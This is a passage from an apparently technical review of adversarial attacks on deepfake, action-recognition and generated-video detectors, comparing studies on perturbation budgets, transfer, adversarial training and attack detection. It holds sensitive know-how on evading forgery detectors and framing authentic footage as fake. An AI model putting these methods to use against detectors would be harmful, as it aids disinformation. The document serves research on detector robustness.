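| EfficientNet-B7, by NTech Lab | 70.0% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| XceptionNet, by Team WM | 12.5% | 42.8% | 52.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3, by Team WM | 19.5% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| Mean of all pairs | 38.4% | 60.7% | 67.9% |

Success depends heavily on which detector the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. Larger perturbations tend to transfer better, but size cannot fully explain the differences. In the averaged attack, perturbations computed on NTech Lab's detector and on Team WM's XceptionNet had the same mean size, about 4.6 gray levels, but one set transferred almost twice as well as the other. Mismatched face crops are not the full explanation either, because Team WM's two detectors share a face finder and plain perturbations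 still transferred between them only 12% of the time in one direction and 22% in the other.

The universal patterns fooled the detector they were made for on every video, and someone with no technical knowledge could reuse them. They also suit live streams, where the attacker would only have to track the face. But they could change pixels by up to 40 gray levels, which made them visible. Neekhara and colleagues describe the patterns as fairly imperceptible below about 25 levels.

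Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested transfer among five detectors published between 2017 and 2023. Xception, UCF and RECCE work mainly on the image itself, while SPSL and SRM look for traces of forgery in its frequencies or fine noise. The researchers trained all five on FaceForensics++ and attacked single images with a budget of nine gray levels. They used PGD; FGSM, which takes a single gradient step; and FPBA, which targets both pixels and frequencies. They repeated the attacks on images from Celeb-DF, a collection of face swaps made with another method.

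| Target model and test images | FGSM | FPBA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, FaceForensics++ | 71.7% | 85.8% | 99.6% |
| Another model, FaceForensics++ | 56.5% | 59.9% | 89.8% |
| Same model, Celeb-DF | 48.4% | 45.5% | 65.1% |
| Another model, Celeb-DF | 49.2% | 51.5% | 66.7% |

PGD's 89.8% transfer rate across models is far above the rates that Neekhara and colleagues found, but the conditions were easier. All five detectors were trained on the same data, whereas the contest detectors came from separate teams that prepared faces in their own ways. PGD was also allowed changes of up to nine levels, well above the mean changes of two to three levels in the earlier per-frame attacks.

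The success rates that Serrano and colleagues report are the share of all attacked images that the detector misclassifies, so they also include images it misclassified before the attack. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers analyse adversarial examples, warns that this measure makes attacks look more successful on models that already perform poorly, and proposes using the error rate on unaltered inputs as a baseline.

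The correction matters most for Celeb-DF, where the detectors' average AUC was about 0.80 before any attack, compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 misclassifies about 28% of a balanced test set even at the best threshold. On that assumption, the 66.7% for PGD with another model would mean the attack changed the detector's answer on about 54% of the images it had classified correctly.

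The Celeb-DF results also do not show how well the attacks work without the defender's training data. Only the test images come from Celeb-DF, and the attacker's models and the target models were all trained on FaceForensics++. Serrano and colleagues still conclude that an attacker without that data would be dangerous. In the "same model" rows, the attacker has the target model itself, so PGD would normally succeed about as often on new images. The paper does not explain why PGD's success rate falls from 99.6% to 65.1%.

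In the ImageCLEF 2026 contest, teams had to generate faces that would pass unknown detectors from the organisers and other teams. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) computed perturbations of at most two gray levels against 12 detectors at once. Their 1,002 images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and the other teams' detectors 57.6% of the time. Kim, Kim and Woo suspect that the organisers' detectors resembled the 12 they had trained against.

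Both rates include images that would have passed the detectors unaltered. Even so, 57.6% is close to the 61% average for the contest detectors of 2020, and both are well below the rates for attackers with access to the target detector. Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for the whole picture lost much of its effect on some detectors when software cropped the face first. They could not defeat both kinds of detector with a perturbation of two gray levels.

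### Adversarial training

Serrano and colleagues also retrained their detectors on training sets in which 20% of the images had been attacked. They tried 11 mixtures, with perturbations from one, two or all three attacks, computed either on the detector's own architecture or on several. Retraining barely affected performance on images that had not been attacked. The AUC on FaceForensics++ stayed between 0.94 and 0.96, and on Celeb-DF it rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82 or 0.83.

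The next table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three attacks.

| Attacked images in training | Same model | Another model | Same model, Celeb-DF images | Another model, Celeb-DF images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
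| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

The gains in robustness were large on FaceForensics++, especially from training on all three attacks. On Celeb-DF, most of the mixtures made the detectors slightly easier to attack, and the best one reduced the attack success rate by only about seven percentage points when the attacker used another model.

Even the gains on FaceForensics++ probably overstate the protection from retraining. The researchers computed all the test perturbations on the original detectors and then tested the retrained ones on the same images, so the attacker in the "same model" column has an outdated copy of the target. A white-box attacker would compute fresh gradients on the retrained detector, as RobustBench's tests of image classifiers do, and would probably succeed far more often than 1.1% of the time.

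The detectors also appear to have learned to recognise particular attacks instead of becoming stable under small changes. After training on PGD images, all five detectors limited PGD's success rate to 0.3% or less, but the one-step FGSM attack succeeded 7% to 43% of the time, depending on the detector. FGSM is normally weaker than PGD at the same budget, so a detector that was stable within nine gray levels should have resisted both. In another test, the researchers trained on two of the attacks and tested on a third. The third attack still succeeded on 30% to 36% of images with the same model, and on 56% to 73% of Celeb-DF images with another model. The researchers suggest that the poor results on Celeb-DF were due to overfitting to the traces of known attacks.

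Their summary measure, the attack mitigation rate, is the relative fall in the attack success rate after retraining, and it can hide these failures. For PGD training on Celeb-DF images, it is about 10%, even though the average success rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. This could happen if the relative changes were averaged over detectors. For example, if one detector's rate falls from 10% to 5% and another's rises from 60% to 80%, the relative fall averages about 8%, but the mean success rate rises from 35% to 42.5%.

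### Forged still images

Detectors of generated still images face the same attack without the complications of video. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) mainly attacked a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had trained on images from one generator, ProGAN. The detector also recognised images from ten other generators, with an overall AUC of about 0.97. JPEG compression and blurring lowered the AUC only to 0.94.

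Carlini and Farid set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of genuine images. A perturbation of size 0.02 then cut the share of fakes caught to 50%, and one of size 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which ran from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, a perturbation of size 0.02 changes each value by about a hundredth of a gray level. An ordinary image file stores only whole gray levels, so saving the image erases such a perturbation.

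A version of the attack that survives saving the image changes selected pixels by exactly one gray level. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the fakes pass as real, and changing 4% made about 90% pass. Getting half of the genuine images classified as fake was harder and required changing just under 7% of their pixels. A similar attack on a different detector, built by Joel Frank and colleagues, lowered detection of ProGAN images from 99% to zero by changing half of the pixels by one gray level.

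Two other attacks needed no separate computation for each image. Pasting the same visible patch of 24 by 24 pixels, about 1% of the picture, onto each fake lowered the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. The other attack altered an input to the StyleGAN generator that controls fine details such as freckles, without editing the finished image. A single setting of this input produced realistic faces that lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.17.

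For a transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own smaller, less accurate detector and changed images by one gray level to fool it. The same images lowered the target detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. Carlini and Farid add that a forger often has easier options, such as uploading different generated faces as a profile picture until one passes. This takes ten attempts on average if the detector catches 90% of fakes.

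Newer detectors have fared no better against white-box attacks. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) attacked six detectors using PGD perturbations of up to eight gray levels on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. Evasion succeeded on 97% to 100% of the fakes that each detector had caught, but these rates mean little for five of the six, which had caught fewer than 9% of the fakes before the attack. The sixth, D3, recognised 736 fakes before the attack and 24 after it. Framing, which makes detectors label real images as fake, gives clearer evidence for all six. They correctly passed between 653 and 995 of the real images before the attack, and none passed more than 11 after it.

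### Whether faint cues make forgery detectors fragile

Forgery detectors may be easier to attack than ordinary image classifiers because the evidence they use is faint. If real and fake frames differ by a gray level or two in some fine pattern, a perturbation of that size can erase the pattern or add it. The detector has to amplify the pattern to separate the classes, so it also amplifies any perturbation that resembles it. Each gray level of perturbation would then shift the detector's score by a large amount compared with the margin, which is the score's distance from the decision threshold.

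Serrano and colleagues state that reliance on subtle artefacts makes forgery detectors particularly vulnerable, but they did not test this. The high attack success rates that they and Hashmi and colleagues report do not settle the question, because ordinary image classifiers without special training also fail almost completely at budgets of eight gray levels, even though the shape of a dog or a truck is an obvious cue. Detecting any difference would require running the same attack on both kinds of model at smaller budgets.

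Carlini and Farid come closest to comparing forgery detectors with image classifiers. They report that a perturbation of 0.02 reduced the forgery detector to chance performance, and that an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture and image size required one more than 16 times as large. Later in the paper, they put the ratio at roughly ten. The ImageNet figure comes from earlier work by Carlini and David Wagner, not from a matched experiment.

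Chance accuracy is also different for the two tasks, at 50% for a detector with two labels and 0.1% for a classifier with 1,000. If the comparison uses both values literally, the classifier had to fail on nearly every image and the detector on only half of the fakes. The detector's catch rate fell to 0.1% at a perturbation of size 0.1, and using that size would give a ratio of a little over three. The detector would still be more fragile than the classifier, but by much less than in the headline figure.

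Carlini and Farid also found a possible cause of the fragility that is unrelated to forgery itself. The average perturbation that fooled the detector had a regular structure aligned with the 8 by 8 pixel blocks that JPEG uses. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the training data contained a JPEG artefact. If so, the detector may have partly learned a difference in how the real and fake images were saved, and a better training set might remove some of the fragility.

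In *Nearly Solved?*, a university course paper, Levy and Liebmann (2024) compared two forgery detectors that use different kinds of evidence. LaDeDa scores patches of 9 by 9 pixels and averages the results, so it can use only very local detail. The other is built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, whose features describe what a picture contains. The same black-box attack, with a budget of ten gray levels, succeeded on about 70% of the fakes LaDeDa had caught and about 30% of those the CLIP-based detector had caught.

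This fits the idea that faint local cues are easier to attack, but the test is weak. Both detectors performed poorly on unaltered images, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.64, and they differ in many ways besides the size of their cues. Levy and Liebmann did not attack an ordinary classifier for comparison. A black-box search may also fail because the search is weak rather than because the detector is robust. Kim and colleagues likewise found that results depended on the attack when they tested a detector that combines SigLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose vision networks. Conventional processing such as JPEG compression evaded it on only 8% of their fakes, but PGD with access to its gradients evaded it on 96.9%, at a budget of just two gray levels.

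## Laboratory attacks on action-recognition models, which classify whole clips

Action-recognition models take a whole clip and label the action in it, such as archery or juggling. They allow a cleaner test of how time affects an attack than forgery detectors or object detectors do, because they do not depend on faint traces of forgery or have to draw boxes around objects.

Some action-recognition models extract features from each frame and feed them to a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. Others use filters that span several frames, as the seven-frame forgery detector does. The usual test sets are UCF-101, with 13,320 videos of 101 actions, and the larger Kinetics-400, with 400 actions. A third, Jester, has 27 hand gestures. A single frame is often enough to recognise someone applying lipstick, one of the UCF-101 actions, but it cannot show whether a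 hand is moving left or right, so classifying Jester clips depends more on changes between frames.

### Perturbing only a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, tested whether an attacker has to alter every frame. They made white-box attacks on recurrent networks, using 40-frame clips from UCF-101. Write δₜ for the perturbation of frame t and ‖δₜ‖ for its size, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The attacker minimises

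λ(‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ₄₀‖) − L(f(x + δ), y),

where L is again the model's loss and λ sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. There is no fixed budget. Adding up the sizes favours changes to few frames. Perturbing two frames by 3 and 4 costs 7, while perturbing one frame by 5 costs only 5, although the squared changes add up to 25 in both cases.

The perturbations faded to almost nothing in the later frames, but the network still mislabelled those frames. Wei and colleagues then allowed changes only at the start of each clip.

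| Perturbed frames (of 40) | Clips mislabelled | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Perturbing fewer frames required larger changes, which were about 28 times as large in the last row as in the first. The paper gives no unit for the changes, but they are probably in gray levels. It also does not report how often the network mislabelled unaltered clips, so ordinary errors may account for part of the 59.7%.

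A perturbation in an early frame alters the network's memory, which affects how the network processes the clean frames that follow. The effect can wear off, as in one of four plotted examples, where the last four frames regained their correct labels. Still, a recurrent memory protects much less than the averaging used by Cakiroglu and colleagues, whose detector usually withstood an attack on three of 11 frames.

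To test the role of memory, Wei and colleagues replaced the recurrent part of the network with a plain average over frames. Perturbing the first 20 frames fooled this network on 87.3% of clips, compared with 95.2% to 100% for three recurrent networks. Perturbations computed on the averaging network fooled an LSTM, a recurrent network with a long memory, on 96.8% of clips, a higher rate than on the averaging network itself. These results support the idea that memory spreads the perturbation, but the test was probably small, since the percentages fit totals of only 62 to 69 clips. If so, the gap between 87.3% and 96.8% is six clips.

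An attacker without access to gradients can also look for the frames that matter most. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) describes a method in which the attacker removes the perturbation from one frame at a time and queries the model. If the model still gives a wrong label with high confidence, that frame contributes little to the attack, and the attacker can leave it clean.

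### When the attacker does not know where a clip begins

An attack on a live stream needs a universal perturbation. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) computed such perturbations for C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time. Their white-box attacker can change the stream by up to ten gray levels and wants to hide one action without affecting the labels of other actions, since many wrong labels would reveal the attack.

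On UCF-101, a universal perturbation without this second aim made C3D mislabel 84.0% of the "applying lipstick" clips, but only 45.2% of the other clips kept their correct labels. With the second aim included, C3D mislabeled 84.5% of the lipstick clips, and 88.0% of the others kept their correct labels. C3D's accuracy without an attack was 96.1%.

These results assume that the perturbation and the clip start on the same frame. In a live stream they often do not, and the attack loses strength as follows:

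1. The attacker prepares 16 perturbation frames, p₁ to p₁₆, and adds them to the stream in a repeating loop.
2. The classifier cuts the stream into windows of 16 frames. If a window starts where the loop starts, the classifier receives p₁ to p₁₆ in the intended order.
3. If the window starts five frames later, the classifier receives p₆ to p₁₆ and then p₁ to p₅. Every perturbation frame is now in a position for which the attacker did not optimise it.
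4. Windows often overlap, so one video frame can be the tenth frame of one window and the second of the next. Even an attacker who knows the starting frame then needs a perturbation that works in several positions.

Li and colleagues measured how much position matters by computing separate perturbations for the same video frame at different positions in the window. The similarity between perturbations was 0.3 to 0.5 for neighbouring positions and about 0.2 for distant ones, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

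To remedy this, they optimised the loop for all 16 starting points, which is expectation over transformation with shifts in time. They also tried repeating one pattern on every frame, so that it could not be misaligned. The table gives the share of clips of the hidden action that C3D mislabelled, with the figures for the two loops averaged over all starting points.

| Hidden action | Loop made for one starting point | Loop made for all starting points | Same pattern on every frame |
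|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.3% | 84% | 87.6% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.4% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 57.8% | 79.0% | 70.9% |

Misalignment therefore lowers the attack's success rate on lipstick clips by 16 percentage points, but has almost no effect if the attacker has prepared for it. For two of the three actions, repeating the same pattern in every frame was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that C3D relies mainly on appearance in UCF-101, so an attack on it resembles an attack on an image classifier. The repeated pattern was weaker on shaking a hand, which has no close counterpart among the other gestures. It also caused more errors on those other gestures, only 54.8% of which kept their correct labels.

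### Changing only the colour of whole frames

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, shifted the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount and varied the shift from frame to frame. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million if every pixel value can change separately.

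The researchers ran white-box attacks on networks trained on Kinetics-400 and excluded clips that the network already mislabelled. The table gives the mean changes in gray levels, converted from the reported percentages of the pixel range.

| Perturbation | Network | Clips mislabelled | Mean change (gray levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each clip | I3D | 100% | 2.6 |
| Separate for each clip | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 6.1 |
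| Universal | I3D | 93.0% | 40 |
| Universal | R3D | 90.3% | 45 |
| Universal | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 46 |
| Universal | MC3 | 77.1% | 47 |
| Universal, for any starting point | I3D | 83.1% | 46 |

A shift of 2.6 gray levels leaves all the detail in a frame intact, so the single-clip result suggests that sensitivity to change over time is a separate weakness. The universal perturbations far exceed the limits used in most other studies. Making the perturbation work from any starting point lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, even though the mean change was larger.

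Pony and colleagues penalised both the size of the colour shift and its change between frames, rather than setting a fixed budget. For one juggling clip, they computed two successful perturbations. One changed the video by a mean of about 8 gray levels and flickered abruptly, while the other changed it by a mean of 19 levels but did so gradually. They judged the larger one less noticeable. A budget in gray levels is therefore a poor guide to what viewers notice in a video. Some viewers may also mistake a colour flicker for a change in lighting, and Pony and colleagues reproduced the attack in a real scene with a coloured LED bulb.

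### Perturbations computed without any video

In the attacks on C3D and I3D, the attacker had access to the video model. Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, computed universal perturbations using only an image classifier and still photographs, then transferred them to video models. An image classifier computes similar features for neighbouring frames of an ordinary video, so they looked for a perturbation that destroys this similarity.

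The attacker adds each of 32 different perturbations to the same photograph, producing a sequence that resembles a short video. The attacker then optimises the perturbations to make each picture's features less similar to those of the original photograph and to those of the pictures one and two places away in the sequence. The attacker repeats this with 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class, and keeps every change within 16 gray levels.

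Kim, Son and colleagues tested the perturbations on three video network designs, each in two sizes. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-101 image classifier had an average success rate of 79.3% on Kinetics-400 clips and 52.0% on UCF-101 clips. A similar attack that only pushed each frame away from its original reached 65.9% and 30.5%. Part of the gain may come from random noise that the researchers added during optimisation to make the perturbations more general. But with the same amount of computation, separating neighbouring frames helped more than adding more noise.

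The Kinetics figure needs a correction like the one for forgery detectors with high error rates. The six networks mislabelled 28.6% of Kinetics clips without an attack, and the paper does not say whether the success rates exclude those clips. If the rates include them, and the clips stayed wrong under attack, the perturbations changed the label on about 71% of the clips the networks had labelled correctly. The corresponding figure for UCF-101 is about 47%.

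The attack's success rate stayed about the same when the researchers misaligned the perturbation with the clip by one to eight frames, probably because the attack aims to make neighbouring frames differ, wherever they are in the clip. Alternating just two perturbation frames worked about as well as using 32.

### Whether the results apply to current models

These four studies tested only convolutional or recurrent networks. They did not test video transformers, which use attention to relate image patches across frames, or video-language models, which describe a clip or answer questions about it in text. Those models have since become common, and the studies' success rates can't be used to estimate how often attacks on them would succeed.

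The misalignment problem should arise in any system that cuts a stream into windows, whatever the type of network, because the cutting causes it. How far a perturbation spreads from a few frames is harder to predict, since it depends on how a model combines them. Transfer from image models may also weaken. On Kinetics-400, Kim, Son and colleagues found average success rates of 79.3% for perturbations computed on ResNet-101, 73.4% for VGG16 and 64.8% for SqueezeNet, so the choice of image model matters even when all the models are convolutional. Measuring the difference between a transformer and a convolutional network would require matched attacks on both.

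### Detecting an attacked clip

Video also gives defenders more ways to detect an attack. Li and colleagues proposed two, but tested neither. The first labels single frames with an image classifier and raises an alarm if the label changes suddenly within a clip or between clips. They expected this to work on UCF-101 but less well on Jester, where single frames do not identify the gesture. The second checks whether the objects in a clip fit the action, as a football fits a kick but a make-up kit does not. A perturbation that covers the whole stream could avoid the first alarm by producing the same wrong label throughout. The image-model attack may be easier to notice because it makes neighbouring frames unusually dissimilar, which a defender can measure directly.

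A clip with many perturbed frames also provides many samples for a statistical test. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of inputs with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's features just before its final layer. It measures how widely the features vary across the batch and how each input's features respond to slight random noise. Attacked inputs tend to differ from clean ones in both respects.

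To set the threshold, the defender pools the two sets, divides them at random 100 times and recalculates the combined measure each time. The defender raises an alarm if the measure for the original two sets exceeds about 95% of the values from the random divisions. This limits false alarms to 5%, provided that the samples are independent and the clean reference is representative.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 65 UCF-101 videos of people doing archery or applying eye make-up, which they altered with the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues. They compared 40 frames from each attacked video with 40 clean frames from the same class. The method detected 53 of the 65 attacked clips (81.5%) and raised no false alarms when both sets of frames were clean.

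The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is very low. The paper does not give the number of clean comparisons, but even 65 without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 4.5%. Frames from one clip are also far from independent, so the 5% guarantee does not strictly apply. Choosing the reference frames in this test also required knowing the clip's true class, which a defender would not normally know for a suspicious clip.

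The attack on the videos was not designed to evade the defence. Zhou and colleagues did test attackers who knew of the defence, but only on still images, at a budget of four gray levels. These attackers tried to fool the classifier while keeping the test's measure low. Detection fell from 100% to 81.8% for batches of ten images, but stayed at 99.8% or above for batches of 20 or more. The attacks used only five gradient steps, so an attack with more steps might do better.

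An attacker could also perturb fewer frames. Zhou and colleagues attribute their video result to perturbations spread across many frames, but the sparse attack can concentrate them in a few, and they do not report how many frames it altered in this experiment. In their experiments on still images, with a perturbation budget of eight gray levels and batches of 50, the test flagged 65% of batches in which a tenth of the images were attacked. It flagged 5% of batches with one attacked image, no more than the permitted false-alarm rate. If frames behave similarly, the test would usually miss an attack on one frame in 40, which fooled the recurrent network on 59.7% of clips.

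## Laboratory attacks on detectors that rely on motion or flag generated video

A forgery detector that examines motion as well as single frames might be harder to fool. Software that swaps a face frame by frame can leave a slight flicker, and an attacker who hides the flaws in each frame may leave the flicker or add to it. Hussain and colleagues needed larger perturbations to fool the seven-frame network than to fool the single-frame detectors, though they still succeeded. But colour shifts that vary from frame to frame fooled action-recognition models, so sensitivity to change over time can also be a weakness.

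### Altering how strongly a face flickers

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, tested nine face-forgery detectors that take in several frames at once. Three are convolutional, three are recurrent and three are transformers. They suspected that these detectors rely more on how strongly a face's brightness fluctuates at certain speeds than on what the face does.

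To describe such fluctuations, take the average brightness x(t) of a small patch of the face in each of T frames. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this sequence as a sum of waves:

X(k) = Σₜ x(t) e^(−2πikt/T) = A(k) e^(iP(k)), for k = 0, 1, …, T/2.

The amplitude A(k) gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles during the clip, and the phase P(k) gives its timing. The term for k = 0 is the patch's overall brightness. Gu and colleagues used clips of 16 frames at 25 frames per second for their own detector, so the wave frequencies range from about 1.6 to 12.5 cycles per second.

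In this invented example, a patch's brightness over four frames is the sum of an average of 100, a slow wave and a fast flicker.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Flicker | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Original brightness | 103 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Brightness without the flicker | 102 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Setting the flicker's amplitude to zero changes each frame by one gray level, but the slow wave still peaks in frame 1. Changing the phase would move the peak to another frame, which on a face could make a blink or a lip movement come at the wrong moment. Gu and colleagues expected such changes to be harder to hide, so they altered only the amplitudes.

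They first suppressed one narrow band of frequencies at a time in FaceForensics++ videos. The largest relative falls in AUC were 41.2% for recurrent detectors, 36.8% for convolutional ones and 30.6% for transformers. A 41.2% fall would take an AUC of 0.95 to 0.56, little better than chance.

The researchers then tried four random alterations on six other video collections: suppressing several bands, suppressing one narrow band, shifting strength between slow and fast waves, and adding noise to the amplitudes. They also ran a white-box attack that optimised the amplitude changes for each video. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six collections, including those for the researchers' own detector, SpInShield.

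| Detectors | Unaltered | Four random alterations | Optimised for each video | All amplitude information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (3) | 0.77–0.86 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Convolutional (3) | 0.84–0.92 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Transformer (3) | 0.81–0.88 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.60 |
| SpInShield | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No design was consistently the most fragile. Recurrent detectors' scores dropped the most when one band was missing, but one of them, SLF, had the highest average score of the nine detectors under the random alterations.

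The nine detectors did little better than chance with phase alone (last column), which supports the suspicion that they depend on amplitude. But clips without amplitude information are also very unlike the detectors' training clips, which may explain part of the drop.

The random alterations were small. Judging by the reported image quality, three of them typically changed pixel values by about half a gray level, and suppressing several bands changed them by 1.2 levels. However, Gu and colleagues applied the alterations to face crops that each detector had already prepared, and did not round the results to whole gray levels. A forger has to save a file, which rounds away many changes of this size, and the rest must then survive compression and cropping. The results show which cues the detectors use, but not how often a forger would succeed.

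### Training a detector to ignore amplitude

SpInShield uses a form of adversarial training in which the attack changes amplitudes instead of individual pixels. Each training step works as follows:

1. A small network, the adversary, chooses a factor between 0.55 and 1.82 for each frequency in each patch of the face. Multiplying the amplitudes by these factors produces an altered copy of the clip with the same phases and average brightness.
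2. The adversary adjusts its choices to make the detector mislabel the copy and to shift the detector's internal features, with a penalty for large changes.
3. The detector learns to label the clip and its copy correctly and to give both the same probabilities.
4. Another small network tries to tell from the detector's features whether a clip is an altered copy, and the detector learns features that make this impossible.

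Only the detector is kept after training. The adversary matters because it adapts to the detector's current weaknesses. When Gu and colleagues replaced the adversary with random changes of about the same strength, the AUC under the four random alterations fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

The attack optimised for each video still reduced SpInShield's AUC from 0.93 to 0.66. It could multiply amplitudes only by factors between 0.61 and 1.65, a narrower range than the adversary had used in training, so the drop came from better-chosen changes rather than larger ones.

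SpInShield also remains vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks. Under 20 steps of PGD, its AUC fell to 0.79 when each pixel could change by up to two gray levels, and to 0.65 when the limit was four. Under the same two attacks, the AUC of DFD-FCG, the most accurate of the other nine detectors on unaltered videos, fell from 0.92 to 0.67 and 0.57.

These figures probably overstate how well both detectors resist attack. A successful white-box attack should push the AUC of an undefended detector far below 0.5. DFD-FCG stayed above 0.5 even at four gray levels, so a stronger search would probably have found more errors. SpInShield's true AUC under attack may therefore be well below 0.65.

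### Hiding generated political video

Gu and colleagues studied altered faces, so their findings may not apply to videos generated entirely from a text prompt. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested detectors of such videos on CivicBench, their collection of political footage. It contains 10,800 clips of invented politicians, made by eight freely available generators from the same 1,350 prompts. It also contains 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The researchers chose these generators because their output carries no built-in mark that a detector could look for.

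They trained the detectors on a general collection called AIGVDBench and used CivicBench only for testing. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of CivicBench's real clips. They then attacked the clips with PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and Square, a black-box search that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. An attack counted as successful only if the clip crossed the threshold after its pixels had been saved as whole gray levels. The face-forgery study did not apply this condition to its random alterations.

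Of the six published detectors, the CLIP probe analyzes the content of single frames, and ReStraV tracks how frame features change over time. According to *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues, 2026), D3 uses second-order differences, which measure how much the change between consecutive frames differs from one pair to the next. This D3 needs no training and is unrelated to the image detector of the same name that Hashmi and colleagues attacked. STREAM uses the compressed video stream, while STREAM-MV and MV-MobileNet use only its motion vectors, which record how blocks of pixels move between frames.

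| Detector | AUC without attack | Generated clips flagged, no attack | Generated clips flagged, evasion at 1 gray level | Real clips flagged, framing at 1 gray level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 0.78 | 36.4% | 0% | 100% |
| ReStraV | 0.45 | 0.9% | 0% | 98.6% |
| D3 | 0.48 | 2.8% | 0% | 100% |
| STREAM | 0.71 | 30.9% | 0% | 100% |
| STREAM-MV | 0.60 | 11.1% | 1.8% | 76.8% |
| MV-MobileNet | 0.59 | 8.6% | 4.5% | 34.8% |

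After evasion attacks limited to one gray level, no published detector flagged more than 4.5% of the generated clips, but several had flagged very few before the attack. MV-MobileNet had the highest rate, 4.5%, down from 8.6% without an attack, so it kept about half of its correct detections. ReStraV and D3 flagged almost no clips even before the attack, and D3 was attacked on only 19 clips.

Some of the poor performance without attack comes from frame rates. Most of the generated clips run at eight frames per second, while many real ones run slightly faster or slower, and this affects detectors that measure change between frames. When Cakiroglu and colleagues used only real clips with exactly eight frames per second, D3's AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.71 and ReStraV's from 0.45 to 0.68. In tests by Ben Hayun and colleagues, the AUC of one version of D3 ranged from 0.15 to 0.83 depending on the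 generator.

Results on general collections are stronger evidence that the attacks work, because several detectors perform well there when not attacked. STREAM flagged 93.0% of generated clips in AIGVDBench and 97.9% in GenVidBench, but none in either under an attack of two gray levels. The CLIP probe's detection rates fell from 77.6% and 98.9% to zero. STREAM was therefore no better protected than the frame-based probe, even though it reads the video stream, which includes motion.

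### Making real footage look fake

Framing could help a politician dismiss an authentic recording. At one gray level, it made four of the six detectors flag 98.6% to 100% of the attacked real clips as generated. Each rate is based on 69 clips, so the lower rates for the other two detectors are uncertain. MV-MobileNet's rate of 34.8%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 46%.

At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, a detector correctly classifies nearly all real clips before the attack, however few fakes it catches. Poor detection of generated clips therefore doesn't inflate these results, although it does distort the evasion figures. Even when a detector rarely recognises a fake, a change of one gray level can make it label almost any real clip as generated.

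The same four detectors also failed outside CivicBench, when Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked 71 official statements from the DF26 collection. Before the attack, the six published detectors flagged 10% to 17% of the statements. After framing at one gray level, the four flagged all of them, while STREAM-MV flagged 97% and MV-MobileNet 76%.

False alarms can be common even without an attacker. A platform would normally keep the threshold chosen during training. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on AIGVDBench, the five published detectors that need training flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of CivicBench's real clips and 15.9% to 25.9% of State Department clips.

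### Why motion vectors change so easily

A codec finds a block's motion vector by searching a reference frame for the most similar block and storing the offset between the two. Detectors that use these vectors can appear hard to attack because small pixel changes usually leave the best match unchanged, but occasionally switch it abruptly to another block. The gradient of the vector with respect to the pixels is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation.

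The codec measures dissimilarity with a cost, which in the simplest case is the average absolute difference between the pixels of the two blocks. If the two best candidates have almost the same cost, a tiny perturbation can change which one wins. In this invented example, a block has only four pixels:

| | Pixel values | Cost against the original block | Cost against the altered block |
|---|---|---|---|
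| Original block | 50, 60, 70, 80 | | |
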